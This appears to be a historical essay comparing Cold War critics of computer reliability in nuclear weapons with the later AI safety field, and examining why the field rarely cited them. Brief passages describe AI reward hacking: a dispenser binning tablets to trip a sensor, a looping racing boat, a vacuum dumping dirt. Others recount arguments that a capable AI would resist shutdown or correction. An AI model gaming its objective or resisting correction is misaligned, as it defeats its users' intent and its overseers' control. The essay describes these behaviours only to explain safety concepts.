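# Why modern AI safety rarely drew on the computer-reliability critics of the Cold War

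## The reliability critics of the 1980s and the founders of AI safety

AI safety research aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. It developed after 2000, first among philosophers and online essayists and then, from the mid-2010s, in machine-learning laboratories and university departments. In the 1980s, late in the Cold War, other computer scientists had worked on the similar-sounding question of whether anyone could trust large computer programs, some of them artificially intelligent, with decisions that might start or lose a nuclear war. They concluded that nobody could. AI safety researchers have seldom cited them.

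The earlier critics did not form one school, though later accounts often treat them as one group. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) was a campaigning association. David Parnas was a software engineer who came to oppose one Pentagon programme. Nancy Leveson developed ways to make the software in dangerous machines safer, partly with Pentagon funding.

### The basic terms

An automatic pill dispenser can illustrate the terms specification, verification and validation. Suppose a family buys one for a grandmother who takes one heart tablet a day. The specification states precisely what the machine must and must not do. It must release one tablet at eight each morning and never release a second within twenty-four hours. Verification checks whether the machine meets the specification. The engineers run it through ordinary days, a clock change and a power cut, and look for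 a stray second tablet. Validation checks whether the specification itself fits what the grandmother needs. If her doctor halves the dose, or she takes a tablet from an old bottle before breakfast, a dispenser that has passed every verification test will still release a full tablet at eight, which could harm her.

A hazard is a state of the system that can lead to a loss, such as a death, if outside conditions are unfavourable. For example, it is a hazard if a grandmother's pill tray holds two tablets when it should hold one, even though no harm will follow if she notices. Safety engineers concentrate on the hazard because they can prevent it through design, for instance by making the tray too small for two tablets, but they can't ensure that she notices.

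Alignment, the newer term, is the problem of making a capable AI system pursue the goals its designers intend. If the family replaced the dispenser's fixed program with a learning system, trained to increase the number of tablets that a sensor records as taken, the system might learn that a spoken reminder helps. It might also learn that tipping the tablet into the bin trips the same sensor. The family wanted the grandmother to take her medicine, but they trained the system only to raise the sensor's count. This is close to a failure of validation, except that no programmer wrote the behaviour that went wrong.

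### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

CPSR began as an electronic discussion group. Stanford University Libraries' *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, Records, 1980-2007* dates it to October 1981, when computer scientists from Stanford and Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) started to exchange messages on PARC's internal system about nuclear war and what their profession could do about it. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) reconstructs the early years from archives and from oral histories with seven leading members. The group chose its name in the summer of 1982, registered as a non-profit organisation early in 1983 and soon had chapters in other American cities. Severo Ornstein, a co-founder, had worked early in his career on SAGE, the computerised air-defence network. Brian Cantwell Smith was the first president,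 and Lucy Suchman helped to direct the Palo Alto chapter. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* credited Terry Winograd, an AI pioneer at Stanford who had become a critic of the field, with forming the group, but the archives suggest that more people were involved.

CPSR's members modelled it on Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' movement against nuclear war, and meant to speak as professionals about what their profession knew. In internal discussions, Suchman asked whether they should oppose military computing because it was wrong or because it would not work. Smith pressed for the technical case, which mostly won. An early newspaper advertisement warned that computer failure or human error could "accidentally trigger a nuclear war". According to Finn and DuPont, CPSR differed from other anti-nuclear groups in questioning the reliability of the machines rather than the ethics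 of the arms race. The association later turned towards privacy and civil liberties, and *CPSR dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award* (Schuler, 2013) announced its end.

Ornstein, Smith and Suchman gave the clearest statement of the early position in a 1984 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. They criticised a plan from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which pays for much of the American military's long-range research. The plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". It requested 600 million dollars over five years and offered each service a demonstration: self-driving vehicles for the Army, a "pilot's associate" for the Air Force and a battle-management system for the Navy. This programme was separate from the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the missile shield that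 President Reagan proposed in March 1983 and that newspapers called "Star Wars". The two ran at the same time, and Jacky, in *Against artificial intelligence in weapons*, a collection of his writings from 1985 to 1987, treats them as distinct projects, with artificial intelligence at the centre of Strategic Computing.

Computers and People (1985) reprinted a version of the article that sets out the full argument. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman began with the planners' reasoning, which was that faster weapons push the armed forces to rely on computers. Existing computers are too rigid for the surprises of battle, so the forces fall back on people, who cannot keep up without computers. The planners concluded that the forces needed computers as adaptable as people. They extended this to nuclear weapons, arguing that a defence against strategic missiles would probably demand "almost complete reliance"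 on automated systems.

The three critics agreed with the description of the trap but rejected the proposed way out. American missile-warning systems regularly gave false alarms, and some had set off the early stages of a full alert. A moonrise caused one false alarm, and a flock of geese caused another. A failing chip inserted random numbers into a message about how many missiles were incoming, and an operator once mounted a training tape on the wrong drive, so the system treated an exercise as real. Each time, a person with common sense and enough time to use it had prevented a catastrophe.

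The next step in the argument concerned common sense. A person who gives a friend directions to a house does not mention fallen trees, accidents or flat tyres, because the friend can cope with them using a lifetime's general knowledge. Nobody can predict which piece of that knowledge a situation will require, so nobody can write it all down as rules. An AI system is therefore liable, like any other program, to react wrongly to events its makers did not foresee, and war consists largely of such events. In the *Bulletin* text, which Finn and DuPont quote, the three called this a "fundamental limit on their reliability" and argued against using AI systems "for decision-making in situations of potentially devastating consequence".

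Ornstein, Smith and Suchman wrote that they did not object to military projects as such, or to AI as a technology. They thought that reliable decisions in a nuclear crisis might be impossible, "with computers or with humans". The computer scientist Borning (1987), who surveyed the reliability problem in *Communications of the ACM*, held that the warning systems needed computers because warning times were so short. Misplaced confidence alarmed the critics. They quoted a Senate exchange from April 1984 in which Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, suggested that technology might keep the President from making a mistake. Joseph Biden, then a senator, replied that he had just become convinced he did not want Cooper running the programme.

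The critics aimed their point about common sense at expert systems, programs that apply rules engineers have collected from human specialists. They judged these programs to have less common sense than a small child. Current AI models learn from enormous bodies of text, so the difficulty of writing common sense down as rules no longer determines what they can do. The critics' other point, that designers cannot foresee every situation or rehearse a nuclear war, holds however a machine acquires its knowledge.

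### David Parnas and the software for SDI

Parnas was a professor at the University of Victoria in British Columbia and had advised the Naval Research Laboratory since 1972. Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI* that in May 1985 the Pentagon office in charge of the missile shield asked him to join a panel on battle-management computing for 1,000 dollars a day. He resigned on 28 June and sent eight short essays with his letter. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Doubting Consultant Quits ‘Star Wars’ Panel* (1985) that no other scientist hired by the office was known to have quit. CPSR circulated the essays and counted him an ally, but he did not share all of its objections. He wrote that he had never opposed defence work, had done a good deal of it, and based his case on the features of this one system.

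The first essay in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985), written for readers with no training in programming, explains why software is less reliable than other engineering products. An engineer who designs a bridge or an amplifier works mostly with quantities that vary smoothly. Continuous functions describe these quantities, so a small change in the input brings a correspondingly small change in the output. A bridge that holds at ten tonnes and at eleven will also hold at ten and a half, so a few well-chosen tests cover all the cases in between.

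Digital systems give no such assurance, since one changed bit can send a program down a different path. If a system has few states, engineers can test them all. Computer hardware has a vast number of states, but it consists of many copies of a few small circuits, and engineers can test each small circuit exhaustively. Software also has a vast number of states, but it lacks this repetition. A program whose behaviour depends on 40 independent yes-or-no conditions has 2^40 combinations, about 1.1 trillion, and a tester who tried a million of them every second would need almost 13 days. With 60 conditions, a small number for a real program, the same tester would need more than 36,000 years.

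Parnas considered the obvious remedies. Programmers can divide a large program into modules simple enough to analyse completely, which helps, but the modules can still interact in surprising ways. They can also replace continuous mathematics with formal logic, which handles functions that jump, but in 1985 the logical description of a program was often harder to understand than the program. He called the gap between software and the rest of engineering fundamental and said better technology would not close it.

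The second essay applies this to SDI, where almost every circumstance made the problem worse. Fire-control software relies on assumptions about its targets, and the enemy could change those targets on the day of an attack. Engineers knew how to build programs that keep running when components fail, but in Parnas's experience they had succeeded only where failures were predictable, rare and independent, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold during a nuclear attack. The computations would have hard deadlines, yet nobody could work out the heaviest load they might face. The system would also be the largest software project anyone had tried, with many kinds of sensors and weapons, each running its own software that its makers could change separately.

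The case centred on testing. Military software becomes reliable as programmers fix the failures that appear in the field. Parnas described how the armed forces flew programmers out to ships by helicopter, and how debugging notes covered the walls of the trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield's first realistic test would be the war it was built for, and that war would end before anyone could correct the code. He concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence" that the builders had succeeded.

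Others in the field thought Parnas had gone too far. Charles Seitz of Caltech, who sat on a panel with Parnas, told the Los Angeles Times that he was not convinced the project was either feasible or infeasible. John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, argued in a draft, *Computing for SDI* (1985), that "no law of computer science" rules out verifying even the most complex programs. The draft treats "Parnas and CPSR" as a single opponent. In a letter of 31 July, McCarthy (1985) accused such critics of "speaking beyond their competence" to help the campaign against SDI. The quarrel continued in the RISKS Forum (1985), Peter Neumann's electronic digest on the dangers of computing, where both men contributed to one issue in August. The official panel, the Eastport Study Group, also disagreed with Parnas. Its members came from industry, government and universities,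 and in *A Report to the Director, Strategic Defense Initiative Organization* (1986) they judged that the battle-management software was within reach.

McCarthy is right that no theorem rules out a flawless program of any size, but this does not quite answer Parnas's essays. Parnas wrote that without realistic tests or a usable proof, nobody could know that the program they had was flawless. He did invite a stronger reading when he told a reporter that he did not believe anybody would build the shield. The United States never built it, so their disagreement was never tested. One of the remaining essays extends his doubts to artificial intelligence research.

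### Nancy Leveson and software safety

Leveson started with machines and then turned to their software. She brought system safety to computing, a discipline that aerospace engineers developed in the 1950s to prevent accidents with the first American intercontinental missiles. As she explains in MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, its basic concept is the hazard, and its aim is to find hazards and eliminate or control them. About a week after she started her first faculty post, a system safety engineer at Hughes Aircraft called her for help with a new torpedo that had 15 microprocessors. His colleagues knew how to analyse a torpedo but didn't know what to do about the software.

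Her answer depends on the difference between reliability and safety. A program is reliable if it keeps doing what its specification requires, while a machine is safe if it stays out of the states that lead to losses. A pill dispenser that delivers the wrong dose exactly as specified is reliable but dangerous, while one that locks itself at the slightest fault is unreliable but reasonably safe for a patient who can telephone a neighbour. So the analyst first names the losses that matter and lists the hazards that could produce them, then works backwards from each hazard to what the software would have to do, or fail to do, to cause it. The designers then remove that possibility or add an independent control to guard against it.

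This method requires less than Parnas required of SDI. Engineers need to show only that the program cannot put the machine into a state on the list, not that the whole program is correct, and sometimes they can. But the method offers little protection against a hazard that nobody thought to list.

The best-known case is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine for cancer patients. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documented six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine delivered massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries. The manufacturer had replaced protective hardware used in earlier models with software, so a programming mistake could harm a patient without that hardware to stop it.

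Leveson's relationship with the armed forces was very different from CPSR's. The US Department of Defense sponsored her teaching module, *Software Safety* (Leveson 1987), in the same years that CPSR members were touring the country with a slide show on the risks of computers in war. On nuclear weapons, though, her later position was close to theirs. Leveson (2019) argued in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* that conservative engineering, and the decision to keep software out of critical functions in nuclear command systems, had helped avert catastrophe. By then she had also developed a new theory of accidents and a hazard analysis method based on it, STPA.

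### The two lineages of AI safety

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) dates the formal beginnings of AI safety to the mid-2010s and traces its intellectual roots to Eliezer Yudkowsky's and Nick Bostrom's writings on existential risk, the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses its future. The paper describes the field's first concern as alignment, which researchers often tried to express mathematically.

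Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. At first he wanted to speed up the arrival of machines more intelligent than people. Within a few years he came to think that such machines would be a mortal danger unless someone first learned how to give them the right goals. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum on reasoning and its errors whose members became known as rationalists, and in 2013 the institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the best-known academic version of the argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

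The founders of AI safety feared that a machine good at AI research could improve its own design, and so might go quickly from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Whatever its goal, it would generally achieve more of it with more resources, and less if somebody switched it off. If the goal differed from what people wanted, the machine's competence would work against them, and they might not get a second attempt. Researchers at MIRI concluded that the theory had to be developed before the machine was built, and they worked on logic, probability and decision theory.

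The machine-learning branch of AI safety began with people who were building the systems of the day. By the mid-2010s neural networks, programs that adjust themselves to examples instead of following written rules, were improving fast, and some of their builders worried about how they would behave outside the laboratory. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The paper discusses accidents, which it defines as unintended harmful behaviour caused by poor design, and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nothing in its training rewarded it for leaving vases alone, or cover a mess to avoid seeing it. It might do something dangerous while trying out new ways to clean, or carry habits from an office into a factory where they cause harm. Its owners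 might also be unable to check its work often enough to correct it.

An OpenAI experiment that year demonstrated one of these worries. Researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same few targets repeatedly. Its boat caught fire, collided with other boats and never finished the race, but it outscored human players. Researchers could see the problem without imagining a superhuman machine, and could study it quickly in a laboratory.

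The two lineages differed in method and in how far ahead they looked, but they overlapped. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, had earlier published a paper on logic with Yudkowsky. Both lineages were somewhat separate from AI ethics, a neighbouring field that grew out of the study of algorithms' effects on society. Bo and colleagues describe AI ethics as a distinct camp with its own conferences, focused on fairness, transparency, privacy and accountability. CPSR's later privacy campaigns fit better with AI ethics than with AI safety.

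### What counts as drawing on the older work

AI safety, in either lineage, rarely drew on the reliability critics. Drawing on them here means citing their work, using methods that come from it, or sharing people with their field, and any of these can happen without the others. A researcher may mention Parnas in a footnote and use nothing he proposed. A laboratory may carry out a hazard analysis whose steps go back to Leveson without citing her. Someone may move from one field to the other and leave the old methods behind.

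Influence can be tested only by looking for the citations, methods and people that connect the two groups. Resemblance is not enough, because two groups that think about dangerous machines will independently arrive at some of the same ideas. Loose ancestry is not enough either. Bo and colleagues trace the history of AI safety and AI ethics back to safety engineering, among other fields, and that claim needs the same test. The strands of 1980s criticism also need to be tested separately. An AI laboratory that adopts Leveson's hazard analysis owes something to the engineers who worked on missiles, but the adoption is no evidence that anyone there had heard of CPSR.

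## How much contact there was between the two

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of 383 research papers, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) make the fullest case against the idea that the two groups kept apart. They describe AI safety as a natural extension of the work engineers have long done on aircraft, medicines and computer networks, and they write of the field's "historical roots in systems engineering and safety practices". If they are right, there is little separation to explain.

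They were arguing more about the field's breadth than its origins. Public discussion had come to treat AI safety as the effort to prevent human extinction, which they thought put off researchers who cared about safety for other reasons and gave the public too narrow a picture of the field.

### The review of 383 papers

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of academic publications, completing the search on 1 November 2023. A paper qualified if its title, abstract or keywords contained a term for AI or machine learning, a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word connected with a stage of a system's life, from design to removal. The search returned 2,666 papers. The databases leave out most preprints, so the reviewers added 117 papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, including *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They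 then discarded papers that were not mainly about AI, showed no clear concern with making AI safe, or applied only to one narrow use, which left about one in seven.

They sorted the remaining papers into eight kinds of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as image classifiers that fail when some training pictures are mislabelled. The second largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes research on what happens inside neural networks, and the third with misspecification, where designers get the requirements wrong. The smallest group covered undesirable behaviour by the system itself. It contains the mathematical work on machines that rewrite their own code or resist correction, and the papers that discuss human extinction directly.

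Ordinary engineering safety was not one of the eight kinds, so the review gives no percentage for it. But the order of the groups supports the reviewers' main point that peer-reviewed research on AI safety includes a lot of work on faults in the kinds of system people already build, and rather little on superintelligence.

They based the historical claim on resemblances between current research and older fields. Using a program, they mapped which terms appeared together in titles and abstracts, and matched each of the map's four clusters with an older field. One cluster, research on trust, accountability and harm to people, was paired with aviation and medical safety. They matched research on controlling a learning agent within set limits to control theory, the mathematics of keeping a machine such as an autopilot stable. They paired classifiers that withstand bad data with reliability engineering,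 and defences against deliberate attack with cybersecurity.

These pairings are only resemblances, and the review did not trace citations to find out whether one group had learned from the other. A researcher who wants a classifier to tolerate mislabelled photographs may never have read a book on reliability engineering, since statisticians have long had their own "robust" methods for handling outliers. But formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification, did pass from one field to the other. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh trace its use in AI safety to the verification of ordinary software and hardware. About a tenth of the papers offered algorithms with proofs, and these typically approached safety through some form of verification.

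The selection rules bias the result in both directions. The word "robust" brings in a lot of statistical work that neither the reliability critics nor the founders of AI safety would have considered part of their field. The rule against narrow uses probably removes studies of one machine in one setting, which are typical of Leveson's kind of safety engineering. The review also leaves out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a related discussion site, as its limitations section acknowledges. Writers in the rationalist lineage published much of their work there, so the review can't show whether they had read the engineers.

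At the end of the review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh want AI safety to reconnect with older work that could still be useful, such as Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World*. This advice suggests that the tradition had been broken.

### What the early agendas cited

A more direct test is what the founders cited when they set the field's agenda. Four documents from the mid-2010s are the obvious place to start. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's research programme. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) addressed AI researchers in general. It was first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015 and accompanied an open letter that collected more than 8,000 signatures. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose president is Tegmark, prepared a longer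 companion for potential grant applicants, *A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* came from the machine-learning lineage and, according to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), surveyed 170 papers.

None of the four cites Parnas, Leveson, Borning, Neumann or the article by Ornstein, Smith and Suchman. Two of them do cite John McCarthy, Parnas's opponent over SDI, but for early work on AI unrelated to missile defence. The age of the critics' writings can't fully explain their absence, since Soares and Fallenstein cite an 1836 essay by Edgar Allan Poe, who argued that no mere machine could play chess.

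MIRI's agenda does cite two official documents on trustworthy software from about the same period as the critics. One is the US Department of Defense's 1985 standard for evaluating computer security, published the same year as Parnas's essays. The other is a 1991 British defence standard for safety-critical software. Soares and Fallenstein use both to support a single remark, that people often turn to formal logic when they need extremely high reliability, as with autopilot software. They wanted to know whether an AI system could use similar logic to check a more intelligent successor before building it.

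MIRI also explained why its agenda left out program verification, which it called "absolutely crucial". It knew that researchers in a neighbouring field were already studying the subject, and it wanted to work on neglected problems.

One of Soares and Fallenstein's examples is very close to the 1980s dispute. They suggested that verification techniques could ensure that a military drone obeys certain rules of engagement, but that checking an artificial general that had to run a whole war would be a different problem. Parnas had raised much the same doubt about the battle-management software for SDI. Although Soares and Fallenstein had a far more capable machine in mind, the SDI dispute would have given them a real example, with recorded arguments on both sides.

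*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI* comes closer than the others to the critics' subject. Its 137 references include *Normal Accidents* (1984), in which the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some complex, tightly connected systems are bound to have accidents, and *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan's study of near-disasters with American nuclear weapons. Both appear in the part on forecasting, as models for a proposed study of how competently civilisations handle hard problems, and neither has a role in the parts on designing AI.

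Elsewhere the same document asks what the people who would guard a dangerous AI system could learn from research on preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It suggests a drill that convinces an operator that a crisis is real, to see what the operator does under pressure. Borning's 1987 survey of computer reliability and nuclear war, and the critics' accounts of false alarms in the warning system, would have been natural sources here, but the passage cites nothing. The document also asks why early AI scientists, if they thought much about safety, published so little on it. CPSR's members, some of whom came from AI, had published a good deal, though about the military programs of their own day rather than machines as intelligent as people.

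All four documents share one forerunner. In 1994 Daniel Weld and Oren Etzioni, two AI researchers, published a "call to arms" asking their colleagues to find a formal version of Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that a robot must not harm a human being. They worked on planning programs, which find a sequence of actions that will reach a goal. They warned that society would reject autonomous agents unless someone could make them safe. Soares and Fallenstein had the opposite worry, that society might fail to reject unsafe ones. The reliability critics had already faced that situation, when the Pentagon was eager to rely on systems the critics thought nobody should trust.

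The four documents are not fully independent. The paper by Russell and colleagues shares whole passages with the Future of Life Institute's survey, whose acknowledgements include Soares and Yudkowsky. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* thanks Dewey, and its co-author Paul Christiano had written with Yudkowsky. The lists therefore reflect the reading of one connected group, and counting them as four separate tests would overstate the result. That group did, however, set much of the field's early direction.

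### Early attempts to join the fields

The better evidence of contact comes from writers who set out to combine AI with safety engineering. John Fox and Subrata Das did so in their 2000 book, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*. Fox led a computing laboratory at the Imperial Cancer Research Fund in London, and the book is about programs that help doctors choose and manage treatments, where a small fault can kill a patient. Fox and Das combined conventional software engineering with a method for building intelligent agents. They discussed how such agents should manage hazards and gave their programming language a precise logical meaning so that others could reason about programs written in it. Their examples came from medicine, but they expected the ideas to apply in other dangerous settings.

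None of the four agendas cites this book, though a field that grew out of both traditions might have treated it as a founding text. The book's programs reasoned with explicit knowledge and rules, as expert systems did, while by 2015 the researchers setting those agendas were mostly worried about machines that learn. That difference may explain some of the neglect, but the book's discussion of hazards would still have been of some use to them.

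A second point of contact came from inside the rationalist lineage. In 2013, Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and Joshua Fox, an associate of the institute that became MIRI, published *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* in the journal *Topoi*. The paper argues against giving machines moral rights or trying to make them safe by constraining their behaviour. It proposes a new science of safety engineering that would build machines with human-friendly values and prove that they would keep those values even while improving themselves. Yampolskiy and Fox took the older discipline's name and some of its seriousness about proof, but much less of its method. An engineer from Leveson's field would start with the losses to avoid and put controls around the machine, whereas they wanted safety to come mainly from the machine's own goals, as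 MIRI did.

Their paper had little visible effect on the agendas that soon followed. Russell and colleagues cite another of Yampolskiy's papers, on confining a dangerous AI system, but not this one. The institute's longer survey does the same.

The most substantial contact is in the priorities article itself. Russell and colleagues divide the problem of making AI robust into verification, validity, security and control, and the first two are the engineers' terms. They explain that a proof about an AI system has the form "if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ". A machine can be harmful even if such a statement has been proved correctly. The assumptions φ may be false in the real world, in which case the guarantee no longer applies. Or ψ may be the wrong requirement, so that the machine satisfies it while doing something nobody wanted.

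Their example of a bad requirement is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its own container, it will dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, over and over, because every round adds to its total. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is. A proof can't rule out this kind of mistake, because there is no formal definition of "desirable" to check the requirement against. They add that software engineers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

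This is close to the critics' ground. In the newer notation, Parnas's objection to SDI's fire-control software was that the enemy controlled φ.

Russell and colleagues also cited engineering work on reliable systems. Their references include seL4, an operating-system kernel (the core program on which a computer's other programs depend) that its makers checked mathematically against a formal specification. They also include two books, from 2006 and 2010, on neural networks in high-assurance systems, and a DARPA programme to build military software with formal methods. DARPA, whose 1983 plan had provoked CPSR, was by then funding the kind of proof that Parnas had thought too hard to use in 1985.

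The article says that ordinary software has to be correct only for a fixed and known machine, while an AI system acts in surroundings its designers know only in part. A reader of the 1980s debate would question this contrast. Compilers and operating-system kernels fit the article's description of ordinary software, but torpedoes, radiation machines and missile shields also ran on ordinary software, in surroundings their designers knew only in part. Leveson had built her method around such machines. If the three researchers had started from her examples instead of from verified kernels, they might have found less that was peculiar to AI, though a system that learns would still have been difficult to verify.

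Verification soon lost its prominent place. A year later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* praised a proof covering an aircraft collision-avoidance system as "impressive and successful", but added that such methods were often not feasible for modern machine learning. It instead borrowed a looser idea from software design, the contract, which states what a component will do if its inputs meet certain conditions. Most machine-learning systems have only an implicit contract, that they will work well if the data they receive in use follow the same pattern as their training data. Users usually can't check this condition, and it is rarely true. Programmers had worked with contracts since the 1980s, when the French computer scientist Bertrand Meyer built them into a programming language. The paper's references for the idea include two 2015 talks by the machine-learning researchers Léon Bottou and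 Percy Liang.

Validity, the other idea that crossed over, lasted better. The cleaning robot in *Concrete Problems* exploits its objective in much the same way as the vacuum cleaner, and the idea that a machine can satisfy its instructions but defeat their purpose became central to AI safety.

### Two different charges of neglect

The founders' own documents contradict the accusation that AI safety ignored safety engineering altogether. The founders cited formal verification, control theory and aviation software, and in two of the four documents they gave reasons for not pursuing verification themselves.

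The criticism is still correct in a narrower form. The early agendas used the engineers' work on proof but not their hazard analysis, and none of the four lists includes Leveson. AI safety researchers did become interested in system safety textbooks and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but mostly after 2020.

The citations strongly support the other accusation, that AI safety ignored the critics of the 1980s in particular. The founders wrote about artificial generals, nuclear operators, false alarms and bugs that stay hidden through ordinary testing without mentioning the people who had argued about these things in public thirty years earlier. The closest they came was Perrow and Sagan, social scientists who belonged to neither group.

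A work's absence from a reference list is weaker evidence of no contact than it may appear, because writers choose what to credit. A researcher who learned about the Therac-25 as a student may design more carefully because of it and never cite Leveson and Turner. Members of LessWrong could have discussed Parnas at length without it showing up in the review of 383 papers or the four agendas. A reference list would also look the same whether a writer had never heard of a book or had read it and thought it irrelevant. Soares and Fallenstein's remark about program verification shows that they had considered that subject, but they made no such remark about the critics.

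References don't always show which ideas reached AI safety from the critics' own profession. Russell and colleagues separate verification from validity with two questions, "Did I build the system right?" and "Did I build the right system?" The American software engineer Barry Boehm had made nearly the same pair of questions familiar in his field by the mid-1980s. Russell and colleagues give no source for them, probably because by 2015 computer scientists took them for common knowledge.

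## First explanation: the two groups differed in time, people and money

One explanation for the missing citations is that the two groups rarely met. When researchers wrote the first AI safety agendas in the mid-2010s, the campaign against computers in nuclear weapons had been quiet for more than twenty years. Its members had moved on to other subjects, and foundations had stopped funding it. The new field had different donors, and many of its recruits were too young to remember the dispute.

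The evidence comes from two teams of scholars who were working on other questions, but their findings fit together. Finn and DuPont reconstructed CPSR's first decade because they thought today's technology activists could learn from it. Shazeda Ahmed and her colleagues studied AI safety because its influence was growing, and published *Field-Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* in 2024.

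### CPSR's decline

CPSR was at its largest in 1988 and 1989, with 3,100 dues-paying members in 21 chapters. Finn and DuPont count 2,100 members by 1991 and only 1,800 by 1995. The decline began as the Cold War ended. CPSR had spent its early years explaining that nobody could trust software in a nuclear crisis, and the public was ceasing to expect such a crisis. In April 1990 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which had printed CPSR's attack on Strategic Computing, moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how near the world is to catastrophe, from six minutes before midnight to ten. In 1991 the *Bulletin* set it at seventeen minutes, the furthest from midnight it has ever been.

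The weapons still existed, and some of CPSR's leaders wanted to keep working on the issue. Others wanted to take up several causes at once, and a few thought the association should close. Terry Winograd, president by then, put the question to the members at the end of the autumn 1989 conference.

The association was also running out of money. Its early foundation grants had ended, and Eric Roberts, then the secretary, said that in 1989 it faced its most serious fiscal crisis since its founding. Gary Chapman, the executive director for six years, left to run a project on peaceful uses of technology, and CPSR could not afford to replace him immediately.

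The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a new organisation that campaigned for civil liberties online, rescued CPSR in 1990. Its founders were Mitch Kapor, who had made his money from the Lotus spreadsheet; the programmer John Gilmore; and John Perry Barlow, a former lyricist for the Grateful Dead. With help from Steve Wozniak of Apple and an anonymous donor, they gave CPSR 275,000 dollars, the largest single donation in its history, for work on civil liberties online. Few of CPSR's members had been interested in that subject until then. The next issue of the newsletter dropped nearly all the old subjects and instead carried the EFF's mission statement and Barlow's account of his dealings with young hackers.

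Several of the people who had built the association objected to its direction in emails before a leadership retreat in February 1991. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to "revitalize and refocus" the programme on reliability and risk. He thought it was wrong to assume that world events had ended interest in critical computer systems, especially military ones. Winograd and Ornstein thought the turn to civil liberties was a mistake. Winograd pointed out that lawyers were producing most of the work and that it had little to do with what he knew as a computer scientist, and he suggested splitting CPSR in two. Suchman remarked that people described the association's course as either "drift" or "development."

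CPSR had begun to drift away from the reliability campaign before the gift. Peter Hubbard, a member in San Jose, complained in 1983 of a move away from "the nuclear issue". Chapman recalled that the work on civil liberties began by accident in the mid-1980s, when he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and received good articles on the subject. Chapters chose their own projects, and members did not have to share a political line. The gift made one existing interest the main one when CPSR could not pay for the others.

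By the early 1990s many of CPSR's founders had cut back their involvement or left. The group kept going with a dwindling membership until 2013, overlapping for more than a decade with the institute that became MIRI. But a young AI researcher who came across CPSR in 2005 would have found a group best known for its work on privacy, and might never have heard of its campaign against the missile shield.

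University AI departments were unlikely to pass on the old arguments. DARPA spent about a billion dollars on its Strategic Computing programme between 1983 and 1993, and the programme had broad support among computer scientists, including some at PARC, where CPSR had begun. Organisers of a major computing conference refused CPSR a booth, and some members lost opportunities because so much research money came from the military. AI students in those years were probably more likely to have a supervisor funded by DARPA than one who belonged to CPSR.

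### Where the members and their ideas went

The largest group of CPSR's offshoots works on privacy. In 1991 CPSR started a conference called Computers, Freedom, and Privacy, which ran until 2015. The same year it received 5,000 dollars to organise the first meeting of Privacy International, now a well-known campaigning charity. In 1994 Marc Rotenberg, who had led CPSR's Washington office, became head of the new Electronic Privacy Information Center, which CPSR helped to launch.

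Some of this work still used the old argument about reliability. When the FBI planned to expand its national crime database, CPSR objected on privacy grounds but also argued that the database was unreliable and might wrongly flag innocent people. The FBI dropped a proposed feature for tracking people's movements, including those of people not charged with any crime. According to Roberts, CPSR's 1988 report received public credit for that decision. CPSR won here by the method it had used against the missile shield, a technical analysis of the errors the computers were likely to make.

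CPSR also helped bring participatory design to the United States. Scandinavian trade unionists and researchers had developed it in the 1970s so that workers could help design the systems they would have to use. CPSR hosted the first participatory design conference, and the approach later became common among software designers.

Others took CPSR's concerns into the teaching of computer ethics. Norberto Patrignani, a former member, teaches the subject at the Politecnico di Torino and sits on the ethics committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest professional society in computing. He gave this description of himself in a 2024 reply to a column in Communications of the ACM, where he also offered to help restart CPSR.

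Someone who continued any of this work and became interested in AI around 2015 would have felt more at home in AI ethics than in AI safety. Most of CPSR's successors in the debate about AI therefore belong to AI ethics, the group that AI safety researchers had least to do with.

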